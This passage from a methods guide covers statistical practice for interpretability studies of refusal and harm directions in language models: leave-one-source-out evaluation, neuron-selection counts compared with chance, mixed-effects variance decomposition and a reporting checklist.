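With five sources and 28 layers, the second step requires computing 5 × 4 × 28 = 560 directions. This takes very little compute, because each direction is the difference between two averages and the activations need to be computed only once.

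The result is one accuracy and one AUROC for each of the five sources. The researcher should report all of them, because an average can hide a failure on one source. An interval for the average is only approximate, because any two of the five directions are computed largely from the same sources.

The procedure also gives five choices of layer. If they agree, the layer is a fairly stable finding. If they range from layer 9 to layer 24, the direction may still classify well, but the results can't support a claim about where in the model harm is represented. Researchers can't assume the layer will be stable, because Manek's best layer for evaluation awareness moved a long way when Noël resampled only the items.

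### How often each neuron is selected

To find out how many safety neurons are selected consistently across prompt sources, a researcher can run the selection on each source separately and report how many sources each neuron was selected with. An IoU doesn't show how many such neurons there are.

These counts need to be compared with what chance would produce. Suppose a model has a million neurons and each of five sources selects 1% of them. The table shows how many neurons would be selected by more than one source if each source chose at random and independently of the others.

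| Selected in at least | Neurons expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 sources | 980 |
| 3 of 5 sources | 10 |
| 4 of 5 sources | 0.05 |

If 3,000 neurons are selected in at least four of the five sources, chance can't explain the agreement. The agreement could still have little to do with safety, since some neurons matter for almost any prompt. As a second comparison, researchers should run the same selection on two groups of harmless prompts from each source and count how often the same neurons are selected.

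A neuron with a low selection count may still be important, because the method may sometimes select a near-duplicate instead. Researchers can check for this by grouping neurons whose activations are highly correlated and counting how often the method selects at least one neuron from each group.

The counts can also be used to test whether consistently selected neurons have more effect on behaviour. The researcher disables the neurons selected in all four training sources and measures refusal on prompts from the fifth source, then repeats the test with an equal number of neurons selected in only one source. If both groups affect refusal equally, consistent selection is a poor guide to what a neuron does.

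### Splitting the variance by prompt and model

A mixed-effects model can also show how much of the variation in a result comes from each factor. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, did this for the text that models write. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, worded the request in ten ways, and collected 100 replies for each combination of model and wording. An automatic system scored the ideas for originality. Their model for reply $r$ from model $m$ to prompt $p$ was

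$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mpr},$$

in which every term after the overall average $\mu$ is random. In lme4 this is

```
originality ~ 1 + (1 | model) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | model:prompt)
```

The table shows the share of the variance due to each term. The second column is for the number of ideas in a reply.

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
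|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated replies to the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt mattered almost as much as the model for originality, but hardly at all for the number of ideas, so the variance due to prompts has to be measured separately for each outcome. The design needed repeated replies for each combination because the third row could not be separated from the fourth with only one.

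The 36.4% also depends on the choice of prompts. Four of the ten were minor variations, including a paraphrase and a version with spelling errors, and scored about the same as the baseline on originality. Most of the effect came from prompts that asked for something different, such as one telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. Ten paraphrases would presumably have produced a much smaller share.

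Haase and colleagues report a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for this share. They resampled replies within each combination of model and prompt, so every resample contained the same ten prompts and 12 models. The interval therefore treats the prompts as a fixed effect, although they are a random effect in the statistical model. If the ten prompts represent a larger population with normally distributed effects, the variance between prompts could be anywhere from about half to 3.3 times the estimate. With the other variances held constant, the share would range from about 21% to 66%.

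A study of refusal directions could use the same statistical model, with scores or refusal rates in place of originality, and the variance components would also give the generalizability coefficient. If the scores come from activations, the last row of the table is unnecessary because activations don't vary between runs. The row is needed if the researcher steers the language model and samples its replies.

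### What to report

Barr and colleagues looked at 20 papers in one journal that used mixed-effects models, and six gave no information at all about the random effects. Readers of such a paper can't tell whether its margin of error covers new stimuli. A study of contrast prompts should report:

- the number of sources, framings, requests and models, and which of them are crossed
- the full formula of the statistical model, with any terms the researcher removed and why
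- the effect of harm in each source, with its average and standard deviation across sources
- accuracy and AUROC for each source left out of fitting
- cosines between directions within and across sources
- the layer chosen each time a source was left out
- how many sources selected each neuron, with the number expected by chance
- the scores and labels for every prompt, so that others can fit a different model
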